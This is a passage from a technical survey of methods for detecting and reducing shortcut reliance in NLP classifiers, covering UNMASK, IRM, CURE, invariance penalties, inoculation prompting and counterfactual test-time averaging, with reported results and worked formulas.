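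CausaLM has a weakness because it compares two classifiers. If the classifier trained without access to food learned to use another feature instead, the difference between the two would not equal the effect of food on the original classifier's predictions. The analyst also has to choose the right control concepts.

The method is one of the few that can be applied to topics. Deleting words from a list can't turn a film review into a review of something else, so Feder, Oved and colleagues had no real edits to compare their topic estimates with. They estimated the effect of the film topic at 0.207 on film reviews and 0.140 on electronics reviews, which is at least the expected order. They also trained classifiers on data in which a topic was correlated with the label, then tested them on balanced data. Accuracy was 58.4% with ordinary BERT and 74.2% with the version trained to remove information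 about the topic.

Lemberger and Saillenfest keep the original classifier and change only the vector it receives. They split the vector $x$ into $x^{\parallel}$, the part along the directions that covary with the concept, and $x^{\perp}$, the rest. To turn a text about a man into its female counterpart, they keep $x^{\perp}$ and replace $x^{\parallel}$ with the value that a linear regression, fitted on texts about women, predicts from $x^{\perp}$:

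$$x_{\text{female}} = \left(W x^{\perp} + b,\; x^{\perp}\right)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the coefficients of that regression. In effect, the method asks what a text about a woman would usually look like if everything else in the vector were the same.

Lemberger and Saillenfest tested the method on an extended version of the mood sentences. When gender correlated strongly with mood in training, they estimated an effect of 0.280, compared with 0.225 from actually editing the texts. With balanced training data, the estimate was 0.013, while the edits gave 0.159. They expected an estimate near zero in the balanced case because nothing in the training data tied gender to mood. The classifier may have reacted to the new names as words, or the method may have missed a real effect of gender. A comparison with paraphrases could show which explanation is right.

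On CEBaB's restaurant reviews, the method ranked the effects of the four aspects correctly but overestimated some of them. Changing the service from bad to good raised the rating by 1.36 stars when measured with real edits, while the method's estimate was 2.02 stars.

### Shortcut patterns written as code

All these methods need someone to name the concept first. UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) also automates the search for candidate concepts. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text, for example whether more than half the words of the shorter sentence also occur in the longer one. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description.

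For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 sentence pairs, and 172 remained after faulty and duplicate ones were removed. A statistical filter then kept patterns that were significantly associated with a label in two different parts of the data, with a correction for the number of tests. The pipeline selected the ten best patterns by a score that combines the odds ratio, how common the pattern is, and how reliably it predicts the label.

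Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether the model used a pattern by having GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. They checked with code that the pattern was gone, and had Qwen3-32B judge the label without telling it what the label should be. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with p below 0.01.

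| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
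| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "All" or similar in one sentence, "none" or similar in the other | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

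BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts in three training runs.

The verdict that neither model used the last pattern is uncertain, because the test had only 27 edited pairs. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation did. Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that a test of this size would detect an effect that large only 34% of the time. They still think the pattern is probably unused.

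The positive verdicts also have weaknesses. When a text contained several patterns, the editor tried to remove them all at once. One rewrite of a contradiction about temples in Nepal removed four patterns. The nine patterns are therefore not nine separate shortcuts, and three of them are just different ways of measuring word overlap.

Some of the drops may come from imperfect edits. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that five had shifted the meaning slightly, for instance from "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the right answer, and the model's probability fell by 80 points in those cases, the average drop would be 8 points without any shortcut. Imperfect edits can't explain all the drops, because RoBERTa received the same edits and met the criterion for only six of the patterns.

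### A zero for sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. The patterns it selected were lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent", or "stupid" and "crap", with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough texts to test 13 of these patterns, and BERT used none of them by the pipeline's criterion. Removing a pattern changed the probability by an average of 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 points on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the test correctly avoids flagging genuine signals, and even describe the word patterns as correlations that the models have learned to ignore.

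The second claim doesn't follow, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. An editor who takes "superb" out of a favourable review must leave or add enough other praise to keep it favourable. Suppose "superb" adds 2 to a classifier's log-odds for "positive", and the phrase that replaces it also adds 2. The prediction stays the same even though the classifier uses both. IMDB reviews are also long, averaging 231 tokens, so the rest of the review usually contains plenty of evidence of its sentiment.

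Sentiment classifiers clearly use adjectives. When Feder, Oved and colleagues deleted the adjectives from reviews without preserving the sentiment, the predicted probability of "positive" changed by about 20 percentage points on average. (The table gives 0.397 because it adds the changes for both labels.)

The zero shows that BERT does not depend on the listed words when other words express the same opinion. A classifier that used the shortcut of looking only for "superb" would have failed the test. But an edit that keeps the label can't measure how much the model uses a feature that is part of the right answer.

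Erasure gave the opposite result for the same words. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE to the eight IMDB patterns, accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. An analyst relying on amnesic probing would have concluded that the model needed the patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that LEACE had erased sentiment itself, because the directions that encode whether a review contains "superb" also encode its other praise. They ran these sentiment experiments only once, with one model.

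### Using the patterns to retrain a classifier

Because each pattern is a piece of code, it can sort the whole training set into groups without human annotators. Deep feature reweighting can then use these groups to retrain only the network's last layer, on data in which every combination of pattern and label is equally common.

On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with BERT using groups labelled by hand, whereas UNMASK found its groups without such labels. Six of its ten patterns contained names of identity groups, and together they covered all eight identities used in the evaluation except male and female.

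The benefit depends on which patterns the search finds. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and named none of the eight identities, and retraining with them gave 64.8%. UNMASK's list also includes insults such as "idiot", and removing that word lowered the probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Calling these insults spurious is odd, since an insult is often what makes a comment toxic.

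Another training method, product of experts, combines the main model during training with a simple model that sees only the patterns, so the main model gains less from learning them. With this method, the PMI words did better than UNMASK, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%. With UNMASK's patterns, it weakened the link between identity and toxicity, which reduced false alarms on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but let through more toxic comments about each.

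For language inference, Ravuru and Srivastava used product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of pattern and label. On McCoy and colleagues' test set, where guessing scores 50%, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI. On the pairs that share words without entailment, BERT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, though it varied widely between training runs. Its accuracy stayed below 35% on the two other kinds of pair designed to defeat overlap rules. Deep feature reweighting, which had worked best on toxic comments, was no better than ordinary training here. Inference shortcuts may be spread through the network, so that a new last layer can't correct them.

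### Patterns in preference data

UNMASK's search also runs on data for evaluating reward models, where each prompt comes with answers that people prefer and answers they reject. In RewardBench2, a six-part collection of such data, the strongest pattern was a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information, which was associated with preferred answers at an odds ratio of 161. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on the subject, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

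Ravuru and Srivastava describe these findings as known biases of reward models, but they did not test a reward model. The results are correlations in a benchmark, and some may be legitimate. For example, people may prefer a refusal to reveal personal information because refusing is the right answer.

### Shortcuts without fixed wording or a name

UNMASK can find only patterns that someone can write as a deterministic test. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic, style and other shortcuts based on meaning. "Mentions food" is such a shortcut, since a list of food words would miss the Thai steak. A language model could judge each text instead, as ChatGPT did in the experiments with Bias@C. Ravuru and Srivastava decided against this because of cost and errors. Qwen3-32B agreed with the code on 93.9% of simple test patterns overall, but on only 84.8% of those that combined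 several conditions.

A direction in a model's vectors doesn't depend on particular words, so it could represent food in general. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for such directions without naming what they represent. It takes texts that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction, such as favourable reviews and complaints that the model labels positive. Whatever these texts share in the model's vectors may be a shortcut. The method learns a small set of directions such that the part of each vector along them is enough to produce the shared prediction. It then retrains the model's last layer so that the full vectors still predict the true labels but the shared part does not.

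This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 67.0% to 74.3% on MultiNLI and from 58.5% to 79.9% on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose slightly on MultiNLI but fell from 92.2% to 88.5% on CivilComments. These gains can't be compared directly with UNMASK's. In this study, even deep feature reweighting balanced only by label reached 76.6% on CivilComments, more than UNMASK reports for the version with hand-labelled groups.

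The improvement is also weak evidence that the directions are the model's shortcuts. In a test on chest X-rays, Zheng, Ye and Zhang found that random directions also helped, though less than the learned ones, so part of the gain may come from the retraining itself. The misclassified texts may also share a feature that isn't spurious. A sarcastic complaint that calls the service "great" shares that word with sincere praise, and a sentiment classifier should keep a direction for "great". Eshuijs and colleagues could trace a shortcut through GPT-2 with more confidence because they had planted the actors' names themselves. With an unnamed direction, the analyst still has to read the texts that score highest on it, guess what they have in common, and test the guess by editing.

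## Ways to make predictions invariant to a concept

A developer who finds a food shortcut can try to rebalance the training data, but in experiments by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, this reduced the classifier's reliance on the shortcut without eliminating it. Other methods change the training objective, the model's internal vectors, the training prompts or the way predictions are combined. The methods differ most in the information they require. Some require a record of which training texts mention food, while others require edited texts or data from several sources.

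### Penalising differences between predictions

Any invariant classifier satisfies an independence condition that can be measured on ordinary texts. Veitch and colleagues turn this condition into a penalty and train the classifier to minimise

$$\text{log loss} + \gamma \times \text{penalty}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The marginal penalty compares the predictions for all texts with the concept to those for all texts without it:

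$$D\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each true label and adds the results. In both cases, $D$ is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. Its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(p,p') + \mathbb{E}\,k(q,q') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(p,q)$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are predictions for two random texts with the concept, $q$ and $q'$ are predictions for two random texts without it, and $k$ measures how similar two predictions are. Suppose $k$ is 1 for equal predictions and 0 otherwise. If 80% of the predictions with food are 0.9 and the rest are 0.1, while the predictions without food are evenly split between these values, the squared distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the penalty is stricter than a comparison of averages.

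The training program computes the penalty on each small batch of texts. This requires a concept label for every training text, but no edited texts and nothing extra once the classifier is in use. A rough label may be enough. Veitch and colleagues, for example, used star ratings as a stand-in for sentiment.

The right penalty depends on the causal graph. The marginal penalty suits causal tasks with confounding, and the conditional penalty suits anti-causal tasks and correlations due to selection. To test this, Veitch and colleagues planted a signal in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They tossed a coin for each review and altered the words "the" and "a" according to the result, for example changing "the" to "thexxxxx". The label was the review score, which makes the task anti-causal, and they sampled the reviews so that the coin agreed with the label 30% of the time. They then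 trained BERT with each penalty at various strengths, and reversed the planted signal in each test review to see whether the predicted label changed.

With the conditional penalty, which matches this task, the share of labels that flipped fell to 1.4%. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and the strongest marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy. When the coin agrees with the label 30% of the time, 30% of the reviews with one version of the signal are positive, compared with 70% of those with the other. A perfect classifier reproduces this difference, so the marginal penalty reduces accuracy by discouraging correct predictions.

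The next two tests used sentiment as the concept. In the causal task, the label was whether a review got many helpfulness votes. In the anti-causal task, it was whether the product was tagged "Clothing" (boots, for instance, usually were not). The training data was again arranged so that favourable sentiment and a positive label agreed 30% of the time. In the edited test reviews, adjectives from a list of favourable words were replaced with random ones from a list of unfavourable words, and vice versa.

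In both tasks, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps. But the marginal penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive than ordinary training did. Veitch and colleagues don't explain this result, but the likely reason is that the classifier can use sentiment to bring its average predictions for favourable and unfavourable reviews closer together. Suppose a classifier ignores sentiment and gives "clothing" an average probability of 0.8 for clothes and 0.2 for other products. Only 30% of the favourable reviews are about clothes, so their average prediction is 0.38, while the average for the unfavourable reviews is 0.62. The classifier can close this gap by raising its prediction whenever a review is favourable.

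The matching penalty also gave the most robust accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and label changed, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training data. In MultiNLI, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every sentence pair the same label, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

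These are good results for a method that uses no edited texts, but the adjective lists cover only a small part of the ways people express sentiment. The penalty also compares distributions, so it could miss the classifier that treats restaurant and airline reviews in opposite ways. The conditional penalty needs texts with every combination of concept and label, which the biased training sets of Zhou, Xu and colleagues lack.

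### Guessing which texts break the pattern

If the concept isn't labelled, the classifier's errors on the training data can help identify texts that go against the correlation. For example, a classifier that treats mentions of food as a sign of positive sentiment will tend to misclassify complaints about food, so its errors should include many of these texts.

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Towards Robust Text Classification*, use this idea in two stages. They first fine-tune BERT with an extra term that makes the features in its last layer less correlated with one another. They then freeze everything but the last layer and split each class's training texts by whether the model classifies them correctly. When they retrain the last layer, they give more weight to texts from smaller groups. A further term favours features that are necessary and sufficient for the prediction, which they estimate by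 leaving out one feature at a time.

The table gives worst-group accuracy and overall accuracy. The Yelp reviews have a planted style shortcut, and the beer reviews have added remarks about aroma or appearance.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, retrained | Overall, ordinary | Overall, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 70.7% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 75.2% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
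| Yelp, style | 85.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Beer, concept | 90.0% | 93.0% | 95.4% | 95.3% |

The beer reviews come closest to testing a concept shortcut, and the gain on them is small and uncertain. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, and the beer training set has only 65 highly rated beers with a remark about appearance. The gains on CivilComments and MultiNLI are larger, similar to those of methods that use group labels.

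The weak point is the guess about groups, because a classifier also makes mistakes on texts that are ironic, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Giving extra weight to wrong labels does harm. If the first model fits its training data perfectly, there are no mistakes to learn from.

### Editing the training data

An editor can break the correlation between a concept and the label by reversing the label and leaving everything else alone, or by changing the concept and keeping the label.

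Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) took the first approach in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible, then trained classifiers on both the original and edited reviews. Anything the workers left unchanged, such as the film's genre, occurs equally often with both labels in the combined data, so nobody has to name the concept. Classifiers trained only on the originals did poorly on the edited reviews, and vice versa, but those trained on both did well on both.

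The benefit on other data was uneven. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) states its finding in the title. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) explained that the edits cancel the correlation between the label and everything the workers leave unchanged, including genuine evidence. If a worker changes "delicious soup, generous portions" to "tasteless soup, generous portions", "generous" occurs once with each label. A classifier trained on many such pairs learns to ignore the word, although it's a sign of praise in ordinary reviews. Joshi and He also found that the edits can make an existing spurious correlation worse. More varied edits would help, but workers tend to make the same few kinds of change.

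The second approach corresponds directly to counterfactual invariance. The developer names a concept, adds a version of each text with the concept changed, and gives it the same label. Zhou, Xu and colleagues did something similar when they had ChatGPT add mentions of food to complaints. If the edits are good, the approach leaves the evidence for the label intact.

In a recent example, Matton and colleagues needed balanced training data to classify biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals. The original data had only 173 male paralegals and they needed 500, so they used Claude Opus to rewrite biographies of women to supply the rest. They used equal numbers of edited biographies for both professions because signs of editing could otherwise have become a new shortcut. On test data with the correlation reversed, six language models trained to predict only the label had an average AUROC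 of 0.378 after training on biased data and 0.945 after training on the balanced data. AUROC is the chance that a random text with the positive label gets a higher prediction than a random text with the other label, and guessing gives 0.5.

Generated edits help little if they target the wrong kind of bias. Kocak and colleagues tested RAZOR, which uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite training texts to remove bias, on reviews where each concept was equally common with both labels. Compared with ordinary training, RAZOR slightly lowered accuracy on film reviews for all three models they tried, and raised it on Yelp reviews by 0.25 to 1.75 points. They think RAZOR helped so little because it mainly addresses biases in individual words.

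### Learning from several sources

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the method mentioned earlier that uses differences between data sources to weaken a shortcut nobody has named. It looks for a classifier that is as good as possible in every source, or environment, at once. Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so Grunenwald and colleagues use a common approximation:

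$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \gamma \left( \frac{d\,R^e(w\,\Phi)}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ gives each text a score in log-odds, and $w$ multiplies all the scores. The derivative is zero if scaling the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The penalty is therefore high when a classifier is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another.

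For example, suppose a marker word agrees with the label in 70% of the texts from one source and 90% from another, while the reviewer's wording agrees with it in 75% of the texts from each. In the combined data, the marker agrees with the label 80% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on it. That classifier gives the label indicated by the marker a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a score of 1.386. The derivatives for the two sources are then 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139 and 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139.

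| Cue | Total log loss | Penalty with $\gamma = 100$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker word | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Reviewer's wording | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

IRM prefers the wording because the same probability, 0.75, is right in both sources.

In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on three tasks: predicting whether a book review is helpful, what topic a news article covers, and whether a film plot is a thriller or a romance. For each task, they created a spurious correlation in three ways: through a cue that the label causes, through confounding, and through selection. The correlation was strong in both training environments, but stronger in one. The table shows accuracy on data where the correlation held and on data where it was reversed.

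| Source of the correlation | Task | Holds: ordinary | Holds: IRM | Reversed: ordinary | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes the cue | Helpfulness | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label causes the cue | News topic | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label causes the cue | Film genre | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Helpfulness | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
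| Confounding | News topic | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounding | Film genre | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Helpfulness | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection | News topic | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection | Film genre | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the correlation was reversed and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points when it held. Most of the cues were planted words or the length of the text. The helpfulness task with selection is closer to a natural concept shortcut because its cue was whether the reviewer gave a high or low star rating. On that task, IRM lost 5.5 points when the correlation held and gained 17.7 when it was reversed. If the correlation can only hold or reverse, IRM is the better choice when the chance of a reversal is above about 24%.

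There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The team chose the penalty strength by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which a developer wouldn't have. The results of that search also don't fully agree with the main results. For the confounding cue, ordinary training beat IRM at every penalty strength they tried, on all three tasks and at all four levels of label noise. Grunenwald and colleagues still write that IRM consistently did better, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

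IRM also depends heavily on the choice of environments. If the shortcut is equally strong in all of them, the penalty can't detect it. In the experiments, a small difference in strength was often enough to start reducing reliance on the shortcut, and larger differences reduced it more.

IRM can also have the opposite problem and penalise a classifier for using genuine evidence, if how well that evidence predicts the label varies between environments. For example, a review containing a phrase of praise is more likely to be favourable on a website with a larger share of favourable reviews, although the phrase means the same thing on every website. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the share of each label constant across environments.

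### Biographies and actors' names under IRM

In their biography experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues sampled two training environments, in which the person's gender matched the stereotype of the profession in 99% and 80% of cases. On reversed data, IRM raised average accuracy across the ten pairs of professions from 43.35% to 78.78%.

IRM did better on every pair, but the gains varied widely. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the gain was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2 over three runs, so it could be due to chance. The gains were larger for professions with similar biographies, where the text contains less information besides gender that a classifier can use.

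The experiment also made gender an unusually useful cue during training. The researchers deliberately mislabeled the profession in a quarter of the training biographies, because the words people use about their work would otherwise have been too informative. In a single run with six professions, a classifier with ordinary training still got 70.6% right on reversed data. The researchers also needed to know each person's gender to create the two environments. They could have used the same information to balance the data, so the experiment does not show that IRM can find a gender shortcut that nobody suspected.

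The results for actors' names need even more careful interpretation. In training, 5% of the film reviews contained a planted name, which matched the review's sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. After ordinary training, accuracy was 29.6 points higher with a helpful name than with a misleading one. IRM with a penalty strength of 100 reduced this gap to 5.5 points, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

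The team measured how much a misleading name reduces accuracy, separately for negative reviews with Morgan Freeman and positive reviews with Adam Sandler. The next table also gives the average absolute size of the two effects.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Cost, negative reviews | Cost, positive reviews | Average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
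| IRM, strength 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| IRM, strength 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| IRM, strength 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| IRM, strength 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

The strongest penalty, 100, gives the best average effect, but a strength of 75 is clearly better when the average uses the size of each effect and ignores its direction. At strength 100, adding Adam Sandler's name to a positive review made the classifier more accurate, although the name had been associated with negative reviews in training. The classifier was still reacting to the name, now in the opposite direction, and this partly cancelled the effect of Morgan Freeman's name in the average. Grunenwald and colleagues warn about this cancellation and suggest that DistilBERT may already have had different associations with the two actors.

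All these experiments trained only the last layer of the model. The results may not hold for a fully fine-tuned network, which has many more ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

### Removing the concept from a model's vectors

CURE, by Kocak and colleagues, changes the vectors that a language model passes to the classifier. LEACE also does this, but it uses a single formula, whereas CURE uses several small trained networks. GPT-4o first assigns one main concept to each training review, such as "plot" or "acting", so the developer doesn't have to name the concepts in advance. Kocak and colleagues then train a network to predict this concept from the review's vector.

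Next, they train a content extractor, which turns the vector $x$ into a new vector $g(x)$. It has two goals. The concept network should find every concept about equally likely given $g(x)$, and another network, $h$, should be able to reconstruct the original vector from it. The loss for the extractor has the form

$$L_{\text{concept}} + \gamma\,\lVert h(g(x)) - x \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{concept}}$ is lowest when the concept network is most uncertain. Without the second term, the extractor could succeed by giving every review the same vector. When the team left it out, RoBERTa's accuracy on balanced Yelp reviews was 79.75%, compared with 91.50% for the full method and 89.25% for ordinary training.

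In the last step, another network maps $x$ and $g(x)$ to vectors that point in similar directions, and the developer trains the classifier on the vector for $x$. A margin $M$ sets how similar the two vectors must be. Any difference in direction counts as an error when $M = 0$, while a cosine similarity of 0.8 is enough when $M = 0.2$. The developer can also reverse this step to strengthen the concept's influence, which may help if the correlation will last.

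CURE raised accuracy on balanced reviews by 1.75 to 4.67 points for three small language models. The largest gain was for RoBERTa on film reviews, from 78.83% to 83.50%. The method adds about 3 million parameters and hardly slows the classifier down.

It is less clear that CURE achieves this by removing concepts. Accuracy also rose by 0.5 to 2.25 points on reviews with the same imbalance as the training data, where removing a useful cue should normally lower it. Some of the improvement may come from the added networks. The extractor's two goals also conflict. If $h$ could reconstruct $x$ perfectly from $g(x)$, applying the original concept network to the reconstruction would recover the concept. Uncertain predictions from the concept network therefore don't prove that the concept is gone, which is the problem Kumar and colleagues found with adversarial removal. Kocak and colleagues did not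 edit concepts in reviews to see whether the predictions changed.

### Describing the shortcut in the training prompt

Developers can also reduce an instruction-following language model's reliance on a shortcut by describing the shortcut in the training prompts, as if the model were supposed to use it, and leaving the description out after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*'s ambiance experiment, one instruction that worked was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

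The idea is that training changes a model only as far as its predictions are wrong. If the instruction already makes the model predict higher ratings for ambiance reviews, the examples have less left to teach it about ambiance. The paper gives a rough formula, which can be written as

$$\text{reliance after training} = \text{reliance before} + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

Here $T^*$ is the amount of reliance that the training data reward, $T_s$ is the amount that the instruction produces before training, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the data reward a shift of 1.4 in log-odds and the instruction already produces a shift of 1.0. If $k = 1$, training increases the model's reliance on ambiance by only 0.4 on prompts without the instruction.

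Averaged over at least ten training runs, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost on reversed data because of the spurious correlation. Accuracy hardly improved when the researchers trained the model normally and told it only at test time that reviews in any category can have any rating. Instructions worked better if they referred explicitly to the ambiance category than if they just said "reviews about ambiance". The more an instruction made the untrained model rely on ambiance, the better it worked for training, as the formula predicts, with a correlation of 0.90. On data without the spurious correlation, the method did not significantly reduce accuracy.

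The method requires a developer to know the shortcut well enough to describe it, and it does not remove the shortcut. When given the ambiance instruction again, the trained model relied on ambiance more than a model trained in the ordinary way. The method thus makes the shortcut depend on the prompt, which may be enough for a classifier whose prompt never changes. However, the paper reports accuracy on reversed data, not whether the prediction for an individual review stays the same when mentions of ambiance are removed.

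### Averaging over edited versions

All these methods require training. Counterfactual test-time augmentation, which Matton and colleagues introduced in October 2026, leaves the classifier as it is. For each new text, an editing model writes one version for each value of the concept, for example with food and without it. The classifier makes a prediction for every version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

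$$f_w(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, f(x_s)$$

where $x_s$ is the version with concept value $s$ and the weights $w_s(x)$ add up to 1. If the weights don't depend on whether the original text mentioned food, and the editor works perfectly, a review and its counterpart without food get the same final prediction. This holds for each text separately, so averaging would also correct the classifier that treats restaurants and airlines in opposite ways.

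The ideal weight is the share of training texts with the same relevant content that have concept value $s$:

$$w_s(x) = P(S = s \mid x_Y)$$

By the law of total probability, the average with these weights is the probability of the label given the relevant content alone, which is the best invariant prediction. For the lukewarm complaint, with food in 80% of positive and 20% of negative training reviews, the ideal weight for food is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.44. The average is then 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14, or 0.40, which matches the probability of a positive label given the relevant content alone. The table adds two other reviews and shows the results with equal weights.

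| Content alone | With food | Without food | Ideal weight for food | Ideal average | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The ideal weights depend on the training data, which the user of a language model usually can't see. Equal weights are simpler, and the table shows that they keep the reviews in the correct order but give the wrong probabilities. The order stays correct because the concept shifts the log-odds by a constant, so a review with more favourable content gets a higher prediction in every version, and therefore a higher average for any fixed weights. The size of the error in the probabilities depends on the strength of the shortcut.

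If the model can also assign a probability to a whole text, its probabilities for the edited versions can serve as estimated weights. This works only if those probabilities reflect the same training data as the classifications, and if the editor's versions are equally natural apart from the concept. Matton and colleagues check this without labels. They use the estimated weights only if changing the concept shifts the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average, the typical weights don't almost always favour one version, and the weights vary with the content as the theory predicts. Otherwise, they use equal weights.

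They tested this selection method on six models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one benchmark, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and a sentence at the end gave the user's opinion of it. The other benchmark was the task of telling attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the concept. In the fine-tuning data, the opinion that a solution was incorrect accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones, and gender was linked to profession in the same way. The table gives the average AUROC.

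| Task | Training | Reversed: original | Reversed: averaged | Holds: original | Holds: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Text and label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.961 | 0.725 |
| Mathematics | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.964 | 0.676 |
| Mathematics | No fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.948 | 0.609 |
| Biographies | Text and label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.988 | 0.921 |
| Biographies | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.992 | 0.945 |
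| Biographies | No fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.792 |

For biographies, averaging worked nearly as well as training on balanced data and reduced performance only slightly when the correlation held. For mathematics, the reduction was large because the models had little ability to judge a solution without the user's opinion.

The estimated weights worked well when fine-tuning covered the whole text. With label-only training, they gave an AUROC of 0.814 on reversed biographies, compared with 0.945 for equal weights. Bad weights can therefore make the ranking worse, so the method falls back on equal ones.

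Equal weights can still give poor labels. In the mathematics task, they gave the correct label for only about 52% of the reversed examples, despite an AUROC of about 0.7. This is probably because a value that sounds neutral need not be neutral to the model. The possible opinions were "correct", "incorrect" and "unsure", and in the training data "unsure" appeared with 47.5% of the correct solutions but only 2.5% of the incorrect ones. It was therefore as strong a sign of a correct solution as the opinion "correct", so two of the three versions raised the prediction. By the log-odds formula, a solution with a 0.30 probability of being correct would get predictions of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.02, which average 0.60 and give the wrong label. A different threshold would help, but choosing one requires labelled data.

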